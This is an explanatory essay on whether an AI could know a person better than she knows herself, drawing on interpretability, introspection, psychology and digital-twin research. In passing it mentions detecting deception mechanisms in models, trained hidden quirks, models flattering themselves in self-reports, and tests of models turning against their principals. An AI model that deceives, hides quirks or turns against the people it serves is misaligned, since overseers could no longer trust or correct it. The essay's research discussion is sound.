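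A single unit inside a model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers can't label the units one by one. Instead, they often train a second, simpler network that reproduces the model's internal activity using features that people find easier to interpret. But two networks can give the same output by different methods. Barez and colleagues warn that the simpler network may contain mechanisms that the original lacks, or miss some that the original has. Failing to find a mechanism for deception in the simpler network therefore doesn't show that the original has none.

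Karvonen and colleagues tested whether reading a model's internal states helps predict what the model will do. They showed another AI system a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. In some trials the system could use one of three tools that read the model's internal states. None of the tools improved its predictions. The tools' output almost always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool describes internal states in English, and its descriptions included a causal link between the two for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that altered the model's behaviour.

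The same kinds of tools have worked well when researchers trained a model to have a hidden quirk, because the quirk shows up as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. Ruth's commute would not stand out like that. The owner might find the commute in her internal states while she reads the offer, but it would also find the pay and her daughter there. Better tools may be able to identify which of these affects her decision, but for now it is easier to change the offer and see whether she decides differently.

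### When there is no shortcut

Anyone can work out where the hour hand of a clock will point in a million hours without watching it. Dividing a million by twelve leaves a remainder of four, so the hand will be four hours ahead of where it is now. Some systems may have no such shortcut, a property Wolfram calls computational irreducibility in *A New Kind of Science*. The only way to predict what an irreducible system will do is to go through almost as many steps of computation as the system itself.

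Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that change according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Some produce patterns so intricate that nobody has found a way to work out a later step without computing all the steps before it, but that doesn't prove no shortcut exists. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) describes the claim that most systems have no shortcut as Wolfram's conjecture, and tries to define computational irreducibility precisely. Wolfram writes only that he strongly suspects the overall behaviour of brains is irreducible.

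If he is right, the owner can only find out what Ruth will probably do in June by running the copy until June. The owner could still know before she does, because irreducibility prevents a computer from skipping steps but not from taking them faster. A computer that runs the copy a thousand times faster than real time would get through three months in about two hours. But a thousand such runs, one after another, would take the full three months, so the owner would need many computers to get reliable odds in time. The owner might also get the odds without any explanation shorter than the simulation itself.

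A system can be irreducible in its details and still behave simply at large scales. *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* demonstrates this with cellular automata. The method is to merge neighbouring cells into blocks and look for a new rule that predicts the blocks while ignoring what happens inside them. Such rules exist for automata of every type in Wolfram's classification, including at least one that is irreducible and can compute anything a Turing machine can.

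So even if nobody can predict the firing of Ruth's nerve cells without simulating all of them, a simple rule may still predict whether she accepts a job an hour from home. The result for automata doesn't guarantee that such a rule exists for any particular question about a person. Some of her behaviour may be like what Karvonen and colleagues saw in a model's stories, where a trivial change to the prompt turned the main character's name from Sarah to Anna. They didn't expect anyone to predict such effects from what we can currently say about a model.

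### What Sunday evening is like

The owner can predict when Ruth will go quiet on Sunday evening and what she will say if someone asks what is wrong. It is less clear whether the owner can know how the evening feels to her. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) that we can understand an experience only from a point of view similar to that of whoever has it. Bats find their way by listening to echoes, and we could not learn what this is like for a bat from a complete description of its brain. Nagel thought that people are similar enough to understand one another's experiences. A human owner who has dreaded a Monday would therefore have some idea of how Ruth feels on Sunday evening, but an AI might understand her experience no better than we understand a bat's.

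Frank Jackson made a related argument in 1982. He imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. But she already knew all the physical facts, so Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical. If so, the owner could know every physical fact about Ruth's brain and still not know what her Sunday evenings are like.

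Philosophers have replied in several ways:

- Daniel Dennett denied that Mary learns anything. We think she must because we can't really imagine someone knowing *every* physical fact.
- David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow said that she gains abilities. She can now recognise, remember and imagine red, but she hasn't learned a new fact.
- Brian Loar and others said that she comes to know an old fact in a new way. Similarly, someone can know that George Orwell wrote *1984* without knowing that Eric Blair did, though they are the same man.

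Jackson later gave up his conclusion. If any of these replies is right, the owner could learn all the facts about Ruth's Sunday evenings from the simulation, though it might still be unable to remember or recognise her dread as she can. The owner would also need to work out which of the copy's internal states is the dread, and the only direct evidence for that is what Ruth or her copy says. If Jackson's original argument is right, the owner can't learn all the facts from the simulation, however well it reads those states.

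### Do language models predict themselves best?

Ruth may have another advantage over the owner. She *is* the system they are both trying to predict, so she can imagine getting the offer and notice what she is inclined to do. Researchers can test whether a language model has an advantage like this by comparing its predictions about itself with the predictions another model makes about it from the same evidence.

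Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict small features of their own replies, such as whether a number would be even or what the second character would be. The models were poor at this at first. The researchers then trained Llama on examples of its own behaviour, and trained GPT-4o, a generally more capable model, on the same examples. On new kinds of task, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. When they reversed the roles, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6 per cent of the time. More examples didn't close the gap. After further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched its new behaviour better than its old behaviour.

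Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own reply by working out internally what it would say and then checking that for the feature it was asked about. This would be a kind of simulation, and it would explain why the models failed at questions about longer replies, such as what they would name the main character of a story.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes other researchers' argument that a model's advantage in predicting itself comes simply from resemblance, because models are better at predicting models that resemble them and each model resembles itself most. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect each of them, and found that neither had an advantage in predicting itself.

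*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) examined general tendencies instead of single replies. It measured how often twelve models behaved in certain ways in different situations, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects, and asked each model to predict its own rates. The predictions were scored by correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The models scored +0.04 when given only a description of the situation, and +0.19 when also given a record of their own measured behaviour. Another model given the same record scored +0.28. That is still a weak correlation, and the other model's lead may be small, but being the subject of the record clearly gave the models no advantage. Models also gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves than when asked about AI systems in general.

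The two experiments are compatible. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can report a feature of one reply because the calculation that would produce it already contains that feature. But no single calculation contains the rate at which the model does something across hundreds of situations. Similarly, Ruth may be able to tell how she would react to a job offer tonight without knowing how often she turns jobs down because of the commute.

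Other evidence is mixed too. Mayne and colleagues had observers predict how 18 models would answer slightly altered questions. When the observers also saw a model's explanation of its original answer, they made 11 to 37 per cent fewer mistakes. Other models' explanations of the same answer helped less, even when those models were more capable. But 5 to 15 per cent of the models' own explanations misled every observer.

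Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined experiments in which models seemed to report their own internal states. In some, a simple program that saw only the input did as well as the model. In others, researchers had altered a model's internal states directly and asked it whether they had done so. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt's wording pushed the models towards a concept, and the models often reported tampering that had not happened. The models had probably detected something unusual without being able to tell what caused it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, also calls the results on privileged access mixed.

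### Predicting without a simulation

A behavioural model limited to a few kinds of question can be useful without simulating the mind, just as a shipping firm can use a tide table to look up the time of high water without simulating the sea.

The most accurate method Blandfort and Pawar tried was to predict a model's behaviour in each situation from the average measured behaviour of the other models, which gave a correlation of +0.53. Running the target model itself in new situations designed to resemble the ones in the test gave only +0.14, so having the exact system was of little use when the situations differed from those in the test. The one exception was a test of whether models turn against the people they work for, where running the model gave +0.56, compared with +0.30 for the average of the others.

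A simulation is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for knowing someone better than she knows herself. A perfect one gives the best possible odds and lets the owner find causes that a forecast may miss. But to benefit from it, the owner has to choose the right experiments, give the copy realistic surroundings and interpret the results.

The average worked best where the models were alike. They were mostly weaker in the same subjects, and the average predicted how well they would do with a correlation of +0.83. In tests of whether they followed a set of rules while carrying out tasks, most of the variation was specific to individual models. On one of these tests, the average did slightly worse than no prediction, with a correlation of −0.09. Ruth's reason for staying, her daughter's exams, is also specific to her. The simulation's owner could discover that reason if it thought to simulate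 an evening when the exams were over.

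## How well do people know themselves?

To know Ruth better than she knows herself, an AI would have to be more accurate about her than she is. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how well people know themselves, and have found that accuracy varies a great deal depending on what people are asked.

### Explaining a choice

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices and judgements. In one experiment, 52 shoppers chose the best-quality pair from four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly whether it had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

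They also drew on a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. One solution is to attach a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which he knew was a useless hint. All of these people said that the useless hint had helped them and the real one hadn't.

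Nisbett and Wilson argue that someone who explains her own choice works out a plausible reason for such a choice rather than remembering how she made it. If that reason happens to be the real one, she is right, but a stranger who knew the same facts would be right too.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long application for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant had excellent academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged four of her qualities and then said how much each detail had influenced each judgement. Observers who had not seen the application guessed how such details would influence a person's judgements.

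| What the readers judged | Correlation between readers' reports and real effects | Correlation between readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, where everybody knows academic credentials count. The observers were at least as accurate there, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a very accurate report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

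But the observers did no better than the readers on the other three judgements. Nisbett and Wilson couldn't guess the causes either, since most of the details they expected to influence people had no effect. They found the real causes only by giving different versions to different groups and comparing the results. This suggests that an outsider needs experiments, or a lot of data, to know more than Ruth about why she does things, because an outsider using common sense would come up with the same plausible stories she tells herself.

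### What critics say about the 1977 experiments

Nisbett and Wilson admitted several weaknesses. They had deliberately looked for situations where they expected people to be wrong. Some of the shoppers may have denied that position mattered to avoid looking foolish. The influences the researchers tested may have been only part of the cause, so people could have been right that something else mattered more.

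Comparing groups also doesn't show what influenced any one person. In another of the experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The researchers expected "moon" and "ocean" to make them think of Tide. Across eight such tests, the word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10 to 20 per cent. Students explained their answers by saying, for instance, that their mothers used Tide. But if one student in ten would have given the expected answer anyway, about half of those who gave it were not influenced by the word pairs, and their explanations may have been true.

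The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks raised a different objection in a 2014 review, suggesting that the stockings' position may have had no direct effect. If people look at the pairs from left to right and tend to prefer the latest one when they see no difference, the order in which they looked decides their choice. Someone who denies that position influenced her may then be right about what went on in her mind. Nisbett and Wilson had considered a similar explanation, that shoppers tend to hold off on choosing the first things they see. Still, none of the shoppers said she had simply picked the last pair.

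### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individual people giving a false explanation for a choice. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over a photograph and asked for the reasons. It was usually the one the person had chosen, but three times per person he used a card trick to hand over the other one. People noticed only 13 per cent of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26 per cent counting everything they said in interviews afterwards.

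Most people went on to explain a choice they hadn't made. Independent raters, who didn't know which explanations were which, found them as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some explanations mentioned features that only the substituted face had. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports a similar result from Singapore, where people noticed 16.9 per cent of swaps at the time.

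These percentages count only the people who spoke up. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, about 10 per cent of adolescents spoke up at the time, but over half said later that they had noticed. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, and the researchers swapped eight of each person's choices. People mentioned 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, people correctly identified more than 80 per cent of the swaps they hadn't mentioned, and they rarely mistook a photograph they had really chosen for a swapped one. Their pupils had also widened at the unmentioned swaps, as pupils do when people are surprised.

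Ten people had said nothing about the swaps while explaining their choices. Nine of them told the researchers they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them anyway.

When Grassi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 23 people with black-and-white faces, the evidence was weaker. People mentioned 60 per cent of the swaps, but later identified only 29 per cent of the rest. Their pupils had also widened at the swaps they didn't mention, but that doesn't prove they were aware of the mismatch. Both experiments also gave people five seconds to look at the picture before explaining their choice, and neither used a card trick. So some of Johansson's participants probably did fail to notice, but it is unlikely that they missed 87 per cent of the swaps.

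If Ruth notices a swap and politely invents a reason, she still knows what she wanted. But an observer who learns about her from her explanations will mistake the invented reason for a real one. The same is true of anything she tells her employer to be agreeable.

### When people report their reasons accurately

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) examines decisions in which people weigh several attributes of each option. Each participant made 100 choices between two options described in a table. Some chose between imaginary homes to rent, with nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Others chose between real films, and had to watch the trailer for one of their picks. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute.

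The researchers then estimated the weights from the choices themselves. In the simplest case, a person values a home as

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where each x is the home's score on one attribute and each w is the weight the person gives it. The estimated weights are the ones that best explain which homes she chose. Only about 40 per cent of people followed this full method, while the rest used shortcuts, such as looking at a single attribute. Morris and colleagues allowed for these shortcuts, and they criticise studies from the 1970s and 1980s for assuming that everybody used the full method. That assumption could make an accurate report look like a mistake.

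In two studies with homes, the average correlation between people's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86, and in the study with films it was 0.57. About half the people choosing homes used just one attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these people were excluded. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation for homes. Their average guess was 0.44, and senior professors guessed lower.

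Nisbett and Wilson's theory can explain why people were accurate here, because the attributes were in plain view and everyone would accept size as a reason to rent a home. But observers were less accurate, and the theory implies that they should have been equally accurate. These observers were new participants who saw all the choices that one earlier participant had made and tried to work out her weights. Although only the observers earned more money for better answers, the people reporting on themselves had correlations between 27 and 78 per cent higher and were more likely to identify which shortcuts they had used.

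This doesn't prove that they were observing their own minds, because someone may just remember that she has always hated small homes, which an observer wouldn't know. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because people with more experience of choosing homes were no more accurate. Whether Ruth's advantage comes from introspection or from private memories doesn't matter much for the comparison with an AI. She keeps it as long as the AI can't get the same information.

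However, this experiment only shows that people beat *human* observers. The correct answers came from a statistical model of the 100 choices, so an AI with the same choices could fit the same model and get a perfect score. A fairer test would compare how well people's reported weights and the estimated weights predict their next hundred choices.

Accurate reports of this kind may not require anything specifically human either. *Worth the Weight*, a preprint, describes a similar task in which 436 people and several language models made choices about homes. ChatGPT-4o was less accurate than people at reporting how much weight each feature had in its choices, but three newer models were at least as accurate as people.

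### Predicting how something will feel

People make systematic errors when they predict their own feelings. They tend to overestimate how unhappy they will be after missing a promotion and how happy they will be after winning a prize or getting revenge, according to a passage about this research that Time quotes.

In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and two others (2009) tested whether people predict their feelings about an experience more accurately from information about it or from the reaction of someone who has already had it. Women at a university predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a male student. Some had information about the man, while others knew only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. The second group's predictions were more accurate. The result was similar when 88 students predicted how they would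 feel about another student's evaluation of them. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* puts the improvement at 30 to 60 per cent.

Participants in both experiments believed the opposite, that information about the event would be more useful than a stranger's reaction. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* reports Gilbert as saying that people who want to know how they will feel find it hard to believe that a neighbour's experience could be a better guide than their own best guess.

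The speed-dating result comes from only 25 women, and the situation favoured the stranger, because none of the women had met the man and the stranger was another student at the same university. Ruth has lived through hundreds of Sunday evenings, so a colleague's report of how Sundays feel would probably add less. In 2012 the psychologist Linda Levine and colleagues argued that some earlier studies had exaggerated people's errors by asking them to predict how they would feel about an event, but later asking how they felt in general. People's predictions were more accurate when both questions were about the event.

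The researchers measured how much each woman enjoyed her date by asking her afterwards, and they treated her answer as the truth. So the experiment shows that a stranger's report can predict a woman's feelings more accurately than her own forecast, but it can't show that anyone knows better than she does what she felt on the date.

### Predicting one's own good behaviour

Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, asked whether people usually think they are kinder than others because they overrate themselves or because they underrate everyone else. In one study, 83 per cent of students predicted that they would buy at least one daffodil at a campus charity sale. On average, the students expected 56 per cent of their peers to buy one, but only 43 per cent did. In another study, students predicted that they would give an average of $2.44 of a $5 payment to charity and that others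 would give $1.83. The actual average was $1.53.

So people were fairly realistic about others and far too optimistic about themselves. Dunning describes the method in the magazine The Psychologist and mentions similar questions about voting and about cooperating with a partner. A plausible explanation is that people predict others from what they have seen people do, but predict themselves from their own good intentions. Ruth's intentions are genuine, and she knows them better than anyone else does, but she gives them too much weight when she predicts what she will do.

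But these are averages, which can hide something that individuals know. Suppose 100 people at Ruth's firm say whether they will give to a collection. Eighty say yes, and 38 of them give. Twenty say no, and two of them give anyway. So 56 employees predicted their own behavior correctly. An outsider who knows only that most people don't give can predict that nobody will, and be right about 60 of them.

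Yet the employees' own answers help distinguish those who will give from those who won't, which the outsider's method can't do. Someone who said yes has about a 48 per cent chance of giving, compared with 10 per cent for someone who said no. The same two psychologists found this pattern in experiments published in 2006. People's predictions about themselves were more biased than their predictions about others, but better at telling who would do something from who wouldn't. The best forecaster would therefore be an outsider who asks people what they will do and then corrects for their optimism.

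*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence of poor self-prediction than its headline result suggests. Participants did simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, with a chatbot available on the same page. They used it for 47 per cent of the tasks, compared with a predicted 33 per cent. On the easier versions, the figures were 38 and 20 per cent. But the predictions came from a different group of people, so the study can't show that any individual mispredicted her own behaviour, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. That group had also only said whether they would *prefer* to do each task alone or with AI. A person might prefer to add two numbers herself and still use a chatbot when there is one just below the answer box.

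Their second study, which also compared groups, shows that people can be good at one kind of prediction and bad at a very similar one. On average, people expected to need 99 seconds for a task without help, the way they had worked all their lives, and those who did the tasks that way took about 94. With AI, a newer way of working, they expected to need 43 seconds, but the actual average was 86.

### What friends know

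An old friend may see things about a person that the person misses. In 2010, the psychologist Simine Vazire had 165 people rate their own personalities, and collected ratings of each of them from four friends and up to four strangers. The participants then did a series of tests, including an intelligence test, a group discussion and a stressful speech, to provide evidence about their traits that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of them.

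The most accurate judge depended on the trait. People were the best judges of their own traits related to anxiety and self-esteem, while their friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect, such as intelligence and creativity. People, their friends and strangers judged traits like talkativeness about equally well.

Vazire had predicted this from how easy a trait is to observe and how much people care about having it. Ruth can worry through a whole meeting without anyone noticing, so she has more evidence about her anxiety than her friends do, but everybody can hear how much she talks. Most people want to be intelligent, so they find it hard to judge their own intelligence impartially, while their friends care less about the answer.

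Vazire and Matthias Mehl had already compared how well people and those close to them could predict the people's everyday behaviour. Participants carried a device that recorded short samples of sound over four days, which showed how often they talked, laughed or argued. Close friends and relatives predicted these behaviours as accurately as the participants themselves. Often each knew something the other didn't, so combining their ratings gave a better prediction than either alone.

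Under both findings, an outsider could still judge Ruth better than she judges herself, but for different reasons. She has plenty of evidence about her intelligence but judges it badly, so an impartial observer could judge it more accurately with no more evidence than she has. On anxiety, the observer lacks evidence and would first have to get it, perhaps from her sleep records or her own account. Later researchers tested how well computers judge personality by comparing them with friends.

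### Is there a way of knowing that only Ruth has?

These experiments show how often people are right about themselves, but philosophers disagree about how people come to know their own minds. Their answers bear on whether an AI with better data could ever overcome the disadvantage of not being Ruth.

The oldest relevant account treats introspection as a kind of observation. John Locke compared it to a sense directed inwards, and in the twentieth century David Armstrong described it as one part of the brain scanning another. On this view, Ruth has privileged access to her mind because her brain is connected to itself and not to anyone else's. But a scanner can make mistakes, and another instrument can be more accurate, just as a thermometer detects a slight fever better than a hand does. An AI with good enough measurements, and a theory of what they mean, could therefore know Ruth's mind better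 than she does. We could rule this out in principle only if introspection never erred, and few philosophers now think it is infallible about beliefs, motives or wants.

Peter Carruthers thinks people have even less of an advantage. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argued that we know our own beliefs and decisions by interpreting ourselves, with the same mental ability we use to interpret other people. Ruth has more to interpret, since she can hear her inner speech and notice her mental images and feelings. But she never directly observes the belief or decision behind them. If she catches herself thinking "I can't do another year of this", she still has to work out whether she has decided to leave or is only tired.

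This would explain why people sincerely give false reasons for what they did. It is also compatible with the results about choosing homes, because the choosers could remember what they had been thinking and the observers couldn't. Of all these accounts, Carruthers's leaves the most room for an outsider to know people better than they know themselves. An AI could know Ruth better than she does by interpreting her better, even with less evidence, or by collecting more evidence than she can remember. Her inner speech would still be hard to replace, and Carruthers accepts that she has direct access to it.

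Eric Schwitzgebel doubts even our reports of what we are experiencing right now. In a 2008 paper, *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, he pointed out that many people think they see most of the scene before them clearly. But if they stare straight ahead and slowly bring in a playing card from the side, they usually can't identify it until it is almost in front of them. He also described his wife telling him he was angry about having to do the dishes. He examined his feelings and denied it, but he thought she was usually right on such occasions because she could read his face.

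If Schwitzgebel is right, Ruth may be mistaken about her Sunday evenings, but it doesn't follow that anyone else knows better. The card test works because we can check what a person is able to see, and we have no such check for the exact quality of Ruth's dread. An outsider has a better chance with something like anger, which also shows in a person's face and actions.

According to the fourth account, people know what they think or intend by making up their minds, not by gathering evidence about themselves. Gareth Evans observed that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same facts as you would if they asked whether there will be one, rather than examining your mind. Richard Moran developed this idea in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). When Ruth asks herself whether she intends to resign, she normally answers by considering the reasons for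 and against resigning. In reaching an answer she forms the intention, and so she knows what it is. Moran thinks something has gone wrong if she can only predict her decision from her past behaviour, as though it were someone else's.

An outsider can't know Ruth's intention better than she does, because the decision is hers to make. A forecaster might correctly predict on Monday that she will decide on Friday to stay. But on Monday she hasn't yet formed that intention, so the forecaster can't know it better than she does.

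Moran's account covers only attitudes that respond to Ruth's reasons, such as her intention to resign or her belief that her manager is unfair. She can't make herself less cautious by concluding that she ought to be, and thinking about stockings won't tell her whether their position influenced her. She also may not carry out what she intends, so an observer could still know better than Ruth what she will do.

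## How accurately do AI systems predict individual people?

People who say that computers know us better than our friends do are usually citing a 2015 study by Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell. They studied 86,220 Facebook users who had completed a 100-question test of the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They trained a statistical model on some users to find which Likes go with which traits, then used it to estimate other users' traits from their Likes alone. For comparison, friends of many of the users answered ten questions about them.

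On average, the computer's estimates had a correlation of 0.56 with the users' own test scores, compared with 0.49 for a friend's judgement. The computer needed about 10 Likes to do better than a colleague, 70 for a friend or housemate, 150 for a family member and 300 for a husband or wife.

This part of the study treated what users said about themselves as the right answer. If a user thought she was calmer than she really was, a friend who saw her accurately would score lower for it. So these figures can't show that the computer knew anyone better than she knew herself.

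A second part of the study came closer to premise 5. The researchers tested which set of trait scores best predicted 13 outcomes that psychologists had already linked to personality. The computer's scores did better than the friends' on 12 of the 13, and better than the users' own on four: substance use, field of study, the size of the user's social network and activity on Facebook.

But the study compared the computer with a personality questionnaire, not with what users knew about themselves. The data on substance use came from users' own answers. A woman who smokes every day knows it, even if nobody could guess it from how conscientious she says she is. The computer's scores may also have contained information that has little to do with personality, since someone who Likes a brewery's page probably drinks. And one of the four outcomes was activity on Facebook, where the Likes came from.

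Later studies have also found correlations between people's digital traces and their personalities, but mostly weaker ones. In 2018 Danny Azucar and colleagues combined the results of studies of social media and found average correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. In 2020 Clemens Stachl and colleagues reported a typical correlation of about 0.37 after recording how 624 volunteers used their phones for a month. Neither project tested the claim about friends and spouses, because neither asked friends or spouses to judge the participants. Repeating the original study would be difficult because in 2018 Facebook suspended the app that had collected its data.

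### Twins built from interviews

Researchers now mostly use language models to predict individual people, and give them far more data than Likes. A digital twin is a language model given data about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) made twins of 1,052 American adults. Each person talked with an AI interviewer for about two hours about their life, family, work, health, money and politics. They then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and a Big Five questionnaire, and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

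The researchers first built the twins with GPT-4o, then rebuilt them in a 2026 revision with Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models of late 2026. The twins answered 150 of the survey's questions without seeing the person's answers to them.

| What the prediction used | Answers it got right |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% |
| The person's demographics, such as age, race and politics | 60.4% |
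| The interview | 69.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a model trained for this task | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% |

The last row is test–retest agreement, the share of questions that people answered the same way both times. The row above it is for a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, which the researchers fine-tuned (trained further) on other participants' interviews and answers.

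Predictions based on demographics were barely more accurate than always guessing the most common answer. The interviews and surveys helped much more. With both, Opus 5.5's accuracy rose about two-thirds of the way from that baseline to test–retest agreement.

Some of this improvement came from information that people had given the interviewer. In the interviews, they stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For example, a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work, even if she never says so. When the researchers randomly deleted 80 per cent of each two-hour interview's transcript, the twins' accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent.

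High accuracy doesn't require anything like a simulated mind. A standard statistical method that builds many small decision trees correctly predicted 72.6 per cent of people's answers from their demographics and their other survey answers. But the method had to be trained on about 840 other people's answers to each question it predicted, and Opus 5.5 did as well without them.

The twins were much worse at predicting what people did with money. The games included dividing a sum with a stranger and contributing to a common pot. On a scale from 0 to 1, always predicting the average choice gave an error of 0.28. Twins with only demographics had an error of 0.27, and those with both the interview and the survey had 0.29. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act when money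 or reputation is at stake. If so, an observer could listen to Ruth for two hours and learn a lot about her opinions, but still be unable to predict how she treats a stranger when she has something to lose.

Three members of the team have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. They collected the data before founding it but revised the paper afterwards.

### What "85 per cent" meant

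Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* reported that the twins in the 2024 version of this work replicated people's survey answers "85% as accurately as participants replicate their own answers". This figure is the twins' accuracy divided by the people's test–retest agreement, so it doesn't mean that 85 per cent of the twins' answers were right.

The ratio makes weak predictions look strong. In the 2026 figures, always giving the most common answer is right 59.3 per cent of the time, and people repeat their own answers 79.5 per cent of the time. A twin could therefore get a ratio of about 0.75 without any information about the person. In the revised analysis, the GPT-4o twins built from interviews got 65.6 per cent of answers right, a ratio of 0.83. The Opus 5.5 twins with interviews and surveys had a ratio of 0.92.

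### A test with new questions

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) were less impressed with digital twins. They created a twin of each person by giving GPT-4.1 that person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, thinking skills, economic choices and background. The people and their twins then answered the same questions in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job.

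To measure accuracy, Peng and colleagues divided the gap between a person's answer and her twin's answer by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.833. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
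|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers raised accuracy by only 0.014 over a model given no information about the person. The difference between using 500 answers and using 14 demographic facts was small enough to be due to chance. The 500 answers did improve the correlation, but only to 0.197, which means that the twins' answers account for about 4 per cent of the variation between people. On average, the twins' answers were also closer to those of the model given no information than to those of the people they were meant to imitate. The twins went wrong partly because they reasoned more correctly than real people do.

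### Two ways to calculate a correlation

Peng's correlations are much lower than Park's, partly because the two teams calculated them differently. For its main figures on personality and the games, Park's team correlated each person's whole set of scores with her twin's, then averaged the results over people. Peng's team took one question at a time and correlated everyone's answers with their twins'.

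Suppose Ruth and two of her colleagues, Omar and Jean, rate their agreement with three statements from 1 to 7. Each cell below shows the person's answer, then the twin's.

| Statement | Ruth | Omar | Jean | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honesty matters to me" | 7, 6 | 6, 7 | 5, 6 | 0 |
| "I enjoy meeting new people" | 3, 4 | 5, 4 | 4, 5 | 0 |
| "I often lose my temper" | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 2 | 0 |
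| **Correlation across statements** | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 | |

Ruth's twin appears very accurate when its answers are compared across statements, because it agrees strongly about honesty and disagrees about losing its temper, as she does. But most people would answer in roughly that way, so the twin could have matched her without any information about her. The twins are useless for comparing people, because their answers don't show which of the three colleagues most enjoys meeting people or is most likely to lose their temper. All nine predictions are off by exactly one point, so their accuracy by Peng's measure is still 0.83.

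The same thing happens with real data. In Park's study, twins built from interviews had an average correlation of 0.83 with people's Big Five scores when the researchers compared the five traits within each person, but 0.56 when they compared people with one another on each trait. The difference was much larger in the money games. For twins given only demographics, the correlation was 0.56 across the five games, but 0.04 across people within each game. These twins predicted which games lead people to hand over larger amounts, but not which people would be generous.

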